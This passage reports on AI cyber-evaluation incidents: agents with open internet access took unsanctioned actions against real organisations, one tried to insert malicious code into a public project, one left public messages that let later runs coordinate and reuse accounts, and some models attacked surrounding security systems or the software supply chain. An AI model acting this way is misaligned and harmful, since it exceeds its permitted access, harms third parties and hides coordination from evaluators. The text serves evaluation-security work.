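Agents in separate runs don't always stay separate. AISI's *Incident Report* (August 2026) describes 122 runs of a hacking challenge with seven models. To measure the models' maximum capability, AISI had given them open internet access and turned off the developers' misuse filters. Between 25 and 28 July, agents in ten of the runs took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project, but a human maintainer rejected it. AISI found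 no resulting harm.

One agent also left messages offering to work with others on the same challenge and explaining how to reuse accounts it had set up. Later agents found and used what it had left. Restoring the range between runs would not have removed the messages, because they were on a public website. A replication baseline can therefore become partly a team effort without the evaluator noticing.

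AISI stopped all the affected runs within an hour of the first alert and then paused its riskiest cyber evaluations. Before resuming them, it tightened its controls on internet access, began monitoring evaluations as they run, and reassessed how it designs the tests and their environments. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced on 1 October that most of the institute's evaluation activity could resume. The institute had allowed internet access because real attackers have it, so an agent tested with restricted access may look less capable than it would be in an attacker's hands.

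Evaluators can't yet rely on the models' good behaviour instead. In a test based on the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the surrounding security systems in 56% of runs and Astra never did. But AISI reported on 28 September that in its own simulations, Astra carried out unauthorised attacks on the software supply chain (the outside code that programs rely on) more often than earlier OpenAI models.
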